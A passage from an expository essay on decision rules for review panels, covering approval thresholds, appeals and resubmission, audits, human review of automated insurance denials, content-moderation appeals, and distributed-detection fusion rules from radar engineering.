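Koh (2003), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gives the general theory behind this procedure. Koh shows that the best policy for an organisation that pays for every review is to compare the number of approvals so far with two limits after each verdict. It should approve the item if the count is above the upper limit, reject it if the count is below the lower limit, and otherwise ask for another review. When reviews cost more, the limits are closer together and the organisation stops sooner. Often no combination of verdicts from the first few reviewers would justify stopping, so the organisation can save time by having them all work at once.

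In the costed example, if at most three reviewers are available, the best policy of this kind is to get two reviews and call a third reviewer only if the first two disagree. If reviews were free, the organisation would gain nothing by stopping early and should collect every vote before deciding.

### When unanimity is still the best rule

*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalises these results to committees whose members may differ in ability. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) restates the rule as a weighted vote. The committee adds ln(p1/p2) for each member who approves and ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p2)) for each member who rejects, where p1 and p2 are that member's own approval rates. It approves the item if the total exceeds ln β. When all members are equally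 able, only the number of approvals matters, and the rule becomes the threshold derived above.

The general rule helps with a puzzle that Sah and Stiglitz raise, which is why organisations so often have simple structures when complicated ones give the designer more choices. In their example, a committee divides into two subcommittees, each with its own threshold, and both must approve. If the members are equally able, make independent errors and all vote on every item, no arrangement of subcommittees can beat the best single threshold, because who approved an item carries no information beyond how many did. Sah and Stiglitz suggest a different explanation, that simple structures may cope better with changing circumstances.

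*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2001) concludes that organisations that use pure chains or pure parallel review are usually using an inferior structure. The threshold formula shows why. Suppose that a bad item in the running example does 45 times as much harm as a good item does good. Unanimity is then the best rule for two or three reviewers, but it is better to require three approvals from four reviewers and four from five. A chain that was right when the organisation set it up can therefore become too strict when another reviewer is added.

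Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He lets the organisation choose the reviewers' cut-off as well as its size and approval threshold, and finds that if extra reviewers cost anything, only the pure structures are optimal: a chain when β is above 1 and parallel review when it is below 1. He argues that with the right cut-off, organisations of different sizes perform equally well before costs, so the best one is the smallest that works, which is a chain or a parallel structure.

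The claim about size is doubtful. Koh tests whether the organisation would gain from changing its size or its threshold alone, but not from changing both, as in a move from two of three to three of five. If reviewers are right more than half the time about both kinds of item, that move reduces both errors without any change in the cut-off, so the two committees cannot perform equally well. Koh's result is better read as a reminder that cut-offs matter. An organisation that has to keep a chain can recover some of the good items it loses by having each reviewer approve more readily.

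In *A Note on the Possible Advantage of Size Flexibility in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017) also show that uneven attendance raises the average accuracy of unanimity and lowers that of majority rule. They suggest that unanimity might then be preferable, but their theorem does not establish this. If members are right 80% of the time and the two options are equally likely to be right, unanimity among five is right 66.4% of the time. If three members attend half the meetings and seven attend the other half, this rises to 67.8%, while the accuracy of majority rule falls from 94.2% to 93.1%. Majority rule is still more accurate on average because it is more accurate at each of these sizes.

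A stronger case for unanimity arises when the harm is extreme and there are few reviewers. In the running example, unanimity becomes the best rule once the harm reaches about 23 times the gain with three reviewers, and about 461 times with five.

As with two reviewers, requiring unanimity also works well when reviewers rarely reject good items. If the reviewers in the example approved 99% of good items, unanimity among three would be best once the harm exceeded 2.8 times the gain.

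A chain suits a poor pool because it is more accurate there and needs fewer reviews. If only 100 of the 1,000 items were good and the gains and losses were equal in size, β would be 9 and unanimity would be the best rule for three reviewers. If they worked in sequence and stopped at the first rejection, they would need only about 1.4 reviews per item. A two-of-three rule needs at least two reviews for every item, and about 2.3 on average if the third reviewer is called only when the first two disagree.

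Finally, the model assumes that all reviewers judge the same question, but often they don't. In a firm where each department has a veto, a marketing manager's approval is no evidence that a product is safe, so marketing and finance should not be able to outvote an engineer who thinks it will catch fire. Requiring every department's approval makes sense when each one checks for a different fatal flaw. If the firm worries that its engineers reject too many good products, it can keep the engineering veto and have three engineers decide by majority whether to use it.

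## Appeals and resubmission

Under the rules discussed so far, a rejection is final, but many organisations give rejected items another chance to pass. A patient can appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, and a company can resubmit a rejected proposal.

An *appeal-only stage* is a further review that only rejected items can reach. An item passes if either the first reviewer or the appeal reviewer approves it, so the two are in parallel, even if the appeal reviewer has a higher rank. An appeal can correct a false rejection but not a false approval, because approved items don't reach it. It also adds a false approval whenever the appeal reviewer approves a bad item.

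In the running example, the first reviewer rejects 90 good items and 80 bad ones. If all 170 go to a second reviewer who is equally accurate and errs independently, that reviewer approves 81 of the good items and 16 of the bad ones. Together, the two reviewers approve 99% of all good items and 36% of all bad ones, the same rates as two such reviewers working in parallel.

Usually only some applicants appeal. If s is the probability that an applicant appeals a rejection, an item's approval probability is

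p + (1 − p) s p

and s can differ between good and bad items. The table shows how much this matters. The reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

| Who appeals | Good items approved | Bad items approved | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 810 (90%) | 20 (20%) | – |
| 30% of rejected good items, 10% of rejected bad items | 834 (92.7%) | 21.6 (21.6%) | 74% |
| 10% of rejected good items, 30% of rejected bad items | 818 (90.9%) | 24.8 (24.8%) | 39% |
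| All rejected items | 891 (99%) | 36 (36%) | 57% |
| All rejected good items, no bad items | 891 (99%) | 20 (20%) | 90% |

A rejected item is approved on appeal only if the applicant appeals and the appeal reviewer approves it, so the applicant's decision works like an extra review in series. When applicants appeal 30% of the rejected good items and 10% of the bad ones, the appeal stage approves about 15 good items for each bad one. That ratio falls to 5 if everyone appeals, and to 1.7 if owners of bad items are more likely to appeal. Appeals can therefore be fairly safe when owners of good items appeal more often, but in the first case about 66 good items stay rejected.

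### Why the wrongly rejected might be likelier to appeal

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued on economic grounds that the litigants who appeal will tend to be those whose cases were wrongly decided. Litigants often know something about whether the court made a mistake. If appeal judges can often recognise such mistakes, a litigant with a good case is more likely to win and so more willing to bear the cost of appealing. The state can adjust that cost by charging a fee.

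Suppose approval is worth $1,000 to every applicant in the running example. An appeal is then worth $900 to the owner of a good item, who has a 90% chance of winning, and $200 to the owner of a bad one. If appealing takes $100 of time and paperwork, both will appeal. A fee of $200 raises the total cost to $300, so only the owners of good items will appeal. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the appeal stage approves 81 more good items and adds no false approvals.

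Shavell uses the argument to explain why a society might prefer an appeals process to better trials. More careful trials cost more in every case, while an appeals court hears only the cases more likely to contain an error. In the example, the appeal reviewer reads 90 files instead of 1,000. The losing party, rather than the higher court, starts an appeal because the losing party has the information.

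Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, questioned the result that only legitimate appeals come forward. Shavell (1996) replied in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that the dispute is about his assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. Without that assumption, a judge who knew that only people with good cases appealed could grant every appeal unread, and people with bad cases would then start appealing too.

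The filter also works less well when applicants have different amounts at stake. If approval of a bad item is worth $5,000 to its owner, a 20% chance of winning is worth $1,000, so a total cost of $300 won't deter the owner.

A more practical objection is that many wrongly rejected people never appeal. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from a US health policy research organisation, cites a survey in which only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. Among people with plans from the government-run marketplaces, 34% knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer. People who don't know they can appeal can't judge whether it is worthwhile, and a fee that deters weak cases will also deter people who are very ill or short of money. KFF notes that AI tools may help patients and doctors to appeal.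 If appeals took less money or effort, more wrongly rejected people would appeal, but the filter that Shavell describes would be weaker.

The threat of an appeal may also lead adjudicators to make better decisions in the first place, as Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*. If they can foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal, they will avoid those decisions, and there will be few appeals. A low number of appeals could therefore mean that the threat is working or that people have given up. If the threat were working well, though, we would not expect most filed appeals to succeed.

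### What a reversal rate measures

The reversal rate depends on who appeals, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the first reviewer has a high error rate. In every row of the table above, the first reviewer is the same and is wrong in 11% of all decisions and 53% of rejections, but the reversal rate varies from 39% to 90%. The reversal rate also depends on the appeal reviewer, who makes mistakes too, and it does not measure false approvals.

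Health insurance is a large real example. Private Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people. These plans require doctors to get *prior authorization*, the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives figures for these plans and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs. The table also includes KFF's marketplace figures, which are for claims made after treatment.

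| System | Decisions | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 52.8 million | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 261,000 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 451 million | 19% | under 1% | 34% |

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed about four in five of the denials that people appealed, but the reversed denials were only about 9% of all denials. People didn't appeal most of the rest. Even if every appeal verdict was correct, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere between 9% and 98%. The upper figure is implausible because it assumes that every unappealed denial was wrong, but the appeal figures alone can't narrow the range.

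A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, in which case the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Outside supervision may also affect reversal rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers' Medicare Advantage plans reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this leads the plans to look harder at the first appeal. If so, their high reversal rate is partly due to closer review on appeal rather than worse first decisions.

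The share of denials appealed is a poor guide to how strong the appeals are, because the mix of services and the quality of the first decisions also vary. If people appealed only their strongest cases, lower appeal rates might go with higher reversal rates. Some figures from traditional Medicare in 2022 fit this pattern. Providers appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 20% and won 26%. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, however, Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials appealed (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%).

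Content moderation has similar problems. The item under review is a post or an account, and leaving it online counts as approval. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove or restrict their content. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. The Commission gives no total for all moderation decisions, so the share that users appealed is unknown.

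Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision in 39.1% of them, with a range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing to an error rate that platforms report. But YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", so its low reversal rate may come from many weak appeals rather than careful moderation, although YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded.

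Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies decided 7,770 cases in the same half-year and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. Some of these decisions may not involve any judgement of the content. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that one body, Appeals Centre Europe, finds for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the original post, and that default decisions made up the vast majority of decisions in disputes from Ireland.

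### Human review of denials only

Some rules require every automated denial to go to a human, even without an appeal. *California SB 1120* (2024) forbids health insurers to let an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and allows only a licensed clinician to do so. The law doesn't clearly restrict approvals in the same way. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, but it refers back to a provision that covers only denials and modifications.

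A federal pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has a similar rule. Since January 2026, private technology companies in six states have used AI and clinicians to review requests for selected treatments in traditional Medicare. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the company refuses it, but requires no such step before an approval. West reports in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* that the contractor in Texas says it approves most online requests in real time.

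Under these rules, a request passes if either the software or the clinician approves it, so the two are in parallel. If each were as accurate as a reviewer in the running example, together they would approve 99% of good requests and 36% of bad ones. Unlike an appeals process, this protects patients who would never have appealed. But it doesn't correct the software's false approvals, and it adds the clinician's. With each false approval, the insurer pays for treatment that the patient doesn't need and that may do harm.

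The main argument for checking only denials is that a false rejection can be much worse than a false approval. In *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author warns that wrongful denials can lead to serious health consequences and even death. Another reason is that insurers save money when they deny requests, so they already have a motive to catch false approvals.

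The case is less obvious for WISeR, which was meant to reduce wasteful treatment by preventing false approvals. But incentives favour denial here too. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, explains that the companies earn a share of the spending they avert and lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Early in the pilot, CMS wrote to one company about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* lists human review among the safeguards against inappropriate denials. A rule that checks only denials makes sense as a counterweight to these payments, but it would be a poor choice for a lender whose staff earn commission on every loan they approve.

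Early figures from Texas suggest that the second review changes many outcomes. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), the contractor initially approved about 62% of requests, and physician review raised this to 84%. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the remaining requests. These figures cover a short period in one state, and they don't show how many of the extra approvals were correct.

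Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Relative to other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%. Most of these services are considered low value, but some patients benefit from them, and the fall in total use doesn't show how many of the treatments not given would have helped.

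### Audits of approved items

An audit sends approved items to a second reviewer, as an appeal does with rejected items. An audited item has to pass both reviews, so the two reviewers are in series. An audit can catch false approvals but cannot reverse a rejection. If an equally able auditor reviewed all 830 approved items in the running example, the organisation would reverse 16 of the 20 false approvals, but also 81 correct approvals.

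Applicants seldom contest their own approvals, so an audit usually lacks the information that appellants supply in Shavell's account. The organisation has to choose which approvals to audit. If it audited a random tenth of them, it would catch between one and two bad items and wrongly reverse about eight good ones. If it instead audited approvals with warning signs, and these included half of the bad approvals and 5% of the good ones, it would catch eight bad items and wrongly reverse four good ones.

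In some systems, an outsider has a reason to object to an approval. *EU Number of Appeals*, from Automattic, the company that owns the blogging site Tumblr, explains that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest restrictions on their own content and let people who reported someone else's content contest the decision on their report. If the platform left the post online, the second kind of appeal is against an approval. Arimont's question to the European Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), cites tests by HateAid, a German group that supports targets of online abuse. Of HateAid's complaints about such decisions, 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. As with other reversal rates, it is hard to tell whether the platforms became worse at reviewing complaints or better at making first decisions.

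Random audits can also estimate the rate of false approvals among approved items and of false rejections among rejected ones. Because the organisation chooses the sample, these estimates avoid the bias in appeal statistics, but the auditor's own mistakes still distort them. In the running example, the auditor would object to about 12% of approved items, although only 2.4% are bad. The organisation can correct for this if it knows the auditor's approval rates for good and bad items, p1 and p2. If x is the true share of bad items among those audited, the auditor approves a share p1 − x(p1 − p2). Here that share is 88.3%, which gives x = 2.4%.

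An audit is also less useful once the consequences of an approval are permanent. Under WISeR, a doctor can skip prior authorization and treat the patient first, and the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. This review can still prevent the payment, but it can't undo an unnecessary operation.

### Trying again

Resubmission sends a rejected item back through the whole process. Independent attempts combine like reviewers in parallel, so an item that passes each attempt with probability q passes at least one of m attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. A chain of three reviewers in the running example approves only 0.8% of bad items per attempt, but about 7.7% would pass within ten attempts. A bad item would have an even chance of passing within about 87 attempts. That might be too many for someone filling in paper forms, but not for someone who can automate submissions. The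 same arithmetic applies to a rocket that comes up for launch again after every postponement.

A few resubmissions can still help. The chain approves 72.9% of good items on the first attempt. If every rejected applicant could try up to three times, it would approve 98% of good items and only 2.4% of bad ones. Both rates are better than those of a committee of three that requires two approvals, which approves 97.2% of good items and 10.4% of bad ones. But resubmission takes more work, about 3.6 reviews per item, and delays the good items that fail at first.

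Each new attempt is less likely than the last to get a good item approved. If every rejected applicant tries again, most good items pass early and nearly all the bad ones stay in the pool.

| Attempt | Good items approved | Bad items approved | Good items per bad item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 656 | 0.80 | 820 |
| 2 | 178 | 0.79 | 224 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.79 | 61 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.78 | 17 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.77 | 4.6 |
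| 10 | 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.007 |

If a bad item does nine times as much harm as a good item does good, the organisation should allow four attempts but not a fifth, even if reviews are free. An item that finally passes on its tenth attempt is almost certainly bad. A reviewer who sees only the latest submission cannot know this, so it helps to keep a record of earlier rejections and show it to whoever decides.

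These figures assume that each attempt gets an independent judgement of an unchanged item. If the same people read the same file again, they will probably reach the same verdict, and resubmission will help good and bad items less than the formula predicts. If the applicant supplies a missing test result, the reviewers have better evidence and can separate good items from bad ones more accurately. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions, but each refusal must include a detailed explanation, and the doctor can ask to discuss the case with a specialist. Whether this mostly corrects mistakes or mostly rewards persistence depends on how often doctors come back with something new. An organisation that wants to correct mistakes without rewarding persistence could let applicants resubmit freely when they add evidence and limit how often they can send in the same file.

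## Combining the verdicts of unequal reviewers

An approval threshold counts every approval equally, which makes sense if the reviewers are equally able. On many panels they aren't. When a consultant sits with two trainees, for example, it isn't obvious whether the trainees should be able to outvote the consultant. Engineers designing radar networks worked out an answer in the 1980s.

*Distributed detection* is the theory of how a group of sensors should report to a centre that makes the decision. The founding paper is *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981). According to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007), the main application was radar spread over several sites. Sending data between sites was expensive, so each radar processed its own signal and sent only a summary. In the simplest case the summary is a single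 bit, target or no target, the same restriction that Sah and Stiglitz put on reviewers.

If detecting a target corresponds to approving a good item, the terms translate as follows.

| Distributed detection | Review |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Reviewer |
| Fusion centre | Whoever combines the verdicts |
| Probability of detection | p1, the chance of approving a good item |
| Probability of false alarm | p2, the chance of approving a bad item |
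| False alarm | False approval |
| Missed detection | False rejection |

When reviewers see their task as finding defects, a false alarm is a false rejection. Engineers use "parallel" to describe how sensors are connected, not how much authority each one has. In a parallel network, every sensor reports directly to the fusion centre, which can apply any rule to the reports, including one that gives every sensor a veto. In a serial network, each sensor reports to the next. This arrangement is also called a *tandem* network, which avoids confusion with serial review.

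### The Chair–Varshney rule

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, designed a rule for combining the reports of sensors whose error rates are known, which Tenney and Sandell had not done.

Take one pattern of verdicts, such as an approval from Ann and rejections from Bob and Carol. If their errors are independent, the chance that a good item produces this pattern is Ann's p1 times Bob's 1 − p1 times Carol's 1 − p1. The chance that a bad item produces it is the same product with p2 in place of p1. As with equal reviewers, approving such items pays if the expected gain from the good ones exceeds the expected loss from the bad ones. Dividing one product by the other and taking logarithms turns this condition into a sum:

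Σ ln(p1/p2) over those who approve + Σ ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p2)) over those who reject > ln β

Each reviewer has their own p1 and p2, and β is the stakes ratio. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich later used this weighted vote for committees.

The table gives the weights for an ordinary reviewer from the running example, an expert who approves 95% of good items and 5% of bad ones, and a strict reviewer from earlier, who approves 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones.

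| Reviewer | An approval adds | A rejection adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.50 | −2.08 |
| Expert | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| Strict | 2.08 | −0.46 |

Each reviewer's approvals and rejections need separate weights. A strict reviewer rarely approves a bad project, so their approval counts for more than an ordinary reviewer's. Their rejection counts for very little, because they also reject most good projects.

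Suppose a panel has two ordinary reviewers and the expert, and β is 1, so ln β is zero. If both ordinary reviewers approve and the expert rejects, the total is 3.01 − 2.94, just above zero, and the panel should approve. In the running example, about 36 good items and 4 bad ones get this pattern of verdicts. Before rounding, that is 9.6 good items for each bad one, slightly more than the nine needed to offset the harm of a bad item when β = 1.

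At this stakes ratio, the expert doesn't need extra votes, because any two approvals are enough, as in a simple majority vote. The expert's approval is enough if the ordinary reviewers split (a total of 2.37) but not if they both reject (−1.21). The weights begin to matter when the stakes change. The next table shows the best rule for this panel in the running example, where 90% of items are good.

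| Harm from a bad item, as a multiple of the gain from a good one | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.007 | Approve everything |
| 0.007 to 0.27 | Any one approval |
| 0.27 to 2.7 | The expert's approval, or both ordinary approvals |
| 2.7 to 9.6 | Any two approvals |
| 9.6 to 96 | The expert's approval and at least one other |
| 96 to 3,463 | All three approvals |
| Above 3,463 | Reject everything |

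If a bad item does 20 times as much harm as a good item does good, the best rule requires approval from the expert and at least one of the two ordinary colleagues, even though the expert is a much better reviewer. Before review costs, this rule is worth about 810 times the gain from one good item, compared with 771 for requiring any two approvals and 755 for letting the expert decide alone.

With equally able reviewers, the rule reduces to an approval threshold, k of n. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that counting votes equally in other cases is a choice made for simplicity. But as the table shows, an equal count can happen to be best for unequal reviewers. Requiring every approval (which engineers call AND) is best when any single rejection would bring the total below ln β, and accepting any one approval (OR) is best when any single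 approval would bring it above. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) write in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that both AND and OR are suboptimal for large numbers of sensors.

Nitzan and Paroush reached the same weighting for human experts four years before Chair and Varshney. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains, they showed that if each expert independently gives the right answer with a known probability p, the group should weight each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the special case in which a reviewer, like the expert above, is equally likely to err on good and bad items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies these weights to language models.

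The weights rise steeply with ability. It takes eight people who are right 60% of the time to outvote one person who is right 95% of the time. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, so the group should treat that person's approval as a reason to reject.

### Choosing the cut-offs as well

Chair and Varshney took the sensors' error rates as given, but an organisation can change its reviewers' error rates by asking them to be stricter or more lenient. Tenney and Sandell had already studied how to set two sensors' cut-offs when the penalty for an error depends on both sensors' decisions.

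They showed that, if the observations are independent, each sensor should use the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable its evidence is if the item is good than if it is bad. A reviewer working alone should approve when this ratio exceeds β. With two reviewers, the right cut-off for each depends on the other's error rates.

In a chain of two, one reviewer's verdict affects the outcome only if the other approves. That approval is itself evidence that the item is good, so the reviewer should approve on weaker evidence than someone working alone. In parallel review, the verdict affects the outcome only if the other reviewer rejects, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence. If p1 and p2 are the other reviewer's approval rates, the best cut-offs are

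chain: β × p2/p1

parallel: β × (1 − p2)/(1 − p1)

A reviewer paired with a colleague from the running example should accept evidence 4.5 times weaker than a lone reviewer would need if the two work in a chain, and demand evidence 8 times stronger if they work in parallel. But changing one reviewer's cut-off changes that reviewer's approval rates, and so changes the best cut-off for the other. The designer has to find a pair of cut-offs that are each best given the other. Viswanathan and Varshney point out that several such pairs may exist, in which case the designer has to compare them all.

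Suppose, for example, that half of all items are good and that both errors are equally serious. Each reviewer's impression of an item is a number. These numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for good items and on −1 for bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good items approved | Bad items approved | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, cut-off 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
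| Chain of two, both cut-offs 0 | 70.8% | 2.5% | 15.9% |
| Chain of two, both cut-offs −0.54 | 88.0% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| Two reviewers average their impressions, cut-off 0 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

If both reviewers in the chain keep the cut-off that suits a reviewer working alone, adding the second reviewer does not reduce the average error, because the extra false rejections exactly cancel the false approvals prevented. If both become more lenient, the average error falls by almost a third. An organisation that adds a veto without changing anyone's standards may therefore benefit much less than it could.

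However, each reviewer alone is less accurate with the more lenient cut-off, and is wrong 19.2% of the time at −0.54 compared with 15.9% at 0. Tsitsiklis warns in the survey *Decentralized Detection* that the messages that work best for the group may be very poor decisions individually. A manager who rated these two reviewers on their individual accuracy would push them back towards a cut-off of 0, which is worse for the pair.

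#### Identical reviewers with different cut-offs

Giving equally able reviewers the same cut-off isn't always best. Tenney and Sandell found a case where different cut-offs work better, but it relied on an especially large penalty when both sensors made a mistake, which gives the designer a reason to make them disagree. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, found a case where the aim is only to make as few errors as possible.

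Suppose that half the items are good and that each of two reviewers independently sees an item as strong, fair or weak. A good item looks strong 80% of the time, fair 20% of the time and never weak. A bad item is equally likely to look strong, fair or weak. A strict reviewer approves only strong items, a lenient one approves strong and fair items, and an item passes only if both reviewers approve it. A strict reviewer paired with a lenient one makes the wrong decision 21.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for two lenient reviewers and 23.6% for two strict ones.

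An item that looks fair to both reviewers is probably bad, while one that looks strong to one and fair to the other is probably good. Two lenient reviewers approve both kinds of item, and two strict reviewers reject both. With one of each, the organisation rejects the items that look fair to both reviewers but approves half of the mixed ones.

The gain from giving equally able reviewers different standards is small, about one percentage point, and in many cases there is none. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, proved that two sensors with independent bell-curve observations lose nothing by using the same rule. Tsitsiklis also showed that with many identical, independent sensors, a shared cut-off doesn't slow the rate at which the error falls as the network grows. His survey notes that numerical experiments often find little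 or no loss in smaller networks. An organisation therefore has little reason to set different standards for equally able reviewers, but it doesn't necessarily need to correct a mixture of strict and lenient ones.

A shared cut-off also makes the design much easier to calculate. If 20 sensors all have different cut-offs, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of verdicts to consider. If they share one, only the number of approvals matters, which leaves 21 possibilities. The designer must also choose the fusion rule. Viswanathan and Varshney report 168 possible rules for four sensors and 7,581 for five, even when counting only rules under which an extra approval never turns an approval into a rejection. If the observations are dependent, the design problem is computationally intractable in general, even for two sensors.

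Designers often improve one sensor's cut-off at a time. Tsitsiklis reports that this works well in practice, but it can get stuck at a design that changing any one cut-off would not improve, even though changing two together would. The same could happen in a company that lets each department adjust its own standards.

### Passing one verdict down a line

*Distributed detection by a large team of sensors in tandem* (Papastavrou and Athans, 1992) describes a tandem as a line in which each member makes an observation and sends a yes or no to the next. Each member after the first uses both their own observation and the message they received, and the last member's decision is the team's decision.

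A reviewer in a tandem can overturn an earlier rejection if their own evidence is strong enough, so they need one cut-off for items that arrive approved and another for items that arrive rejected. A veto chain is the extreme case in which no evidence can reverse a rejection.

The extra freedom helps when there are only two reviewers. In the bell-curve example, the first reviewer could use a cut-off of 0. The second could approve anything above −0.83 if the first approved, and only items above 0.83 if the first rejected. Together they would be wrong 9.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the best chain. Viswanathan and Varshney explain why a well-designed tandem of two sensors is never worse than two sensors that report to a separate fusion centre. The second sensor can always reduce its observation to a yes or no and apply the centre's rule, but it can also use the full observation.

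In a long tandem, this advantage disappears because each one-bit message has to carry everything the earlier members have learned. Suppose good and bad items are equally common, and each member forms a favourable or unfavourable impression that is right 80% of the time. Members err independently. The best tandem alternates between members who approve only if both the message and their own impression are favourable and members who approve if either is. With three members, this tandem is wrong 15.2% of the time, and adding more can never bring its error rate below one in seven, or 14.3%. A majority vote of three such people is wrong only 10.4% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 1.2%.

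A member cannot tell whether a favourable message reflects one person's impression or the combined evidence of fifty. If the member can overturn the message, one mistaken impression may override all that evidence, but if the member always passes it on unchanged, the member adds no new evidence.

Tsitsiklis states the general result that when independent sensors report directly to a fusion centre, the probability of error falls exponentially as their number grows. In a tandem that passes single bits, the error never approaches zero if the strength of any one observation is limited. Without such a limit, as with bell-curve observations, the error can approach zero, but generally much more slowly than exponentially. Tsitsiklis suspects that direct reporting usually becomes better than a tandem at a very small number of sensors. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008) cites earlier advice that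 a growing network should expand more in parallel than in tandem.

Each member of a tandem has to wait for the one before, and Viswanathan and Varshney warn that performance drops considerably if a link in the middle breaks. Putting the most able member last is not always best, since the best order can depend on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is.

A proposal that rises through several layers of management with only the label "recommended" or "not recommended" is in a similar position. The organisation could avoid much of the loss by sending all the earlier verdicts with the proposal, so that the last manager has the same information as a fusion centre.

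### Applying the theory to people

The Chair–Varshney rule requires each reviewer's error rates, which engineers often lack even for sensors. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) reports that the detection probability is seldom known, so the optimal rule is impractical and simply counting votes is an attractive alternative.

Guessing the weights can be worse than using none. The earlier panel had two ordinary reviewers and an expert, and a bad item did 20 times as much harm as a good one did good. Giving the expert a veto and requiring one other approval was worth about 40 units more than requiring any two approvals. But if the supposed expert really approves 85% of good items and 15% of bad ones, the same rule is worth about 41 units less than requiring any two.

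It takes a lot of evidence to tell these two experts apart. Out of 20 bad items, the better one would approve one on average and the worse one three, but about 18% of the time the worse one would approve at most one. Many organisations don't have 20 known bad items that a given reviewer has judged. Unless a reviewer has a long record on cases with known answers, equal votes seem the safer choice.

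One way to estimate error rates without known answers is to compare each reviewer with the others. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes scoring each detector against the combined decision of the rest. This works if the rest are usually right, but it marks down a reviewer who spots a problem the others missed. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) considers judges who weight experts by perceived competence, so the weights are only as good as those perceptions. When reviewers share errors, the simple sum counts the same evidence more than once. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated verdicts, but the designer must then also know the correlations.

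The theory also shows how much accuracy is lost when reviewers report only a yes or no. In the bell-curve example, the best chain was wrong 11.2% of the time, while two reviewers who averaged their impressions were wrong 7.9% of the time. No choice of weights can close this gap, because the fusion centre receives the same yes whether the reviewer was enthusiastic or hesitant.

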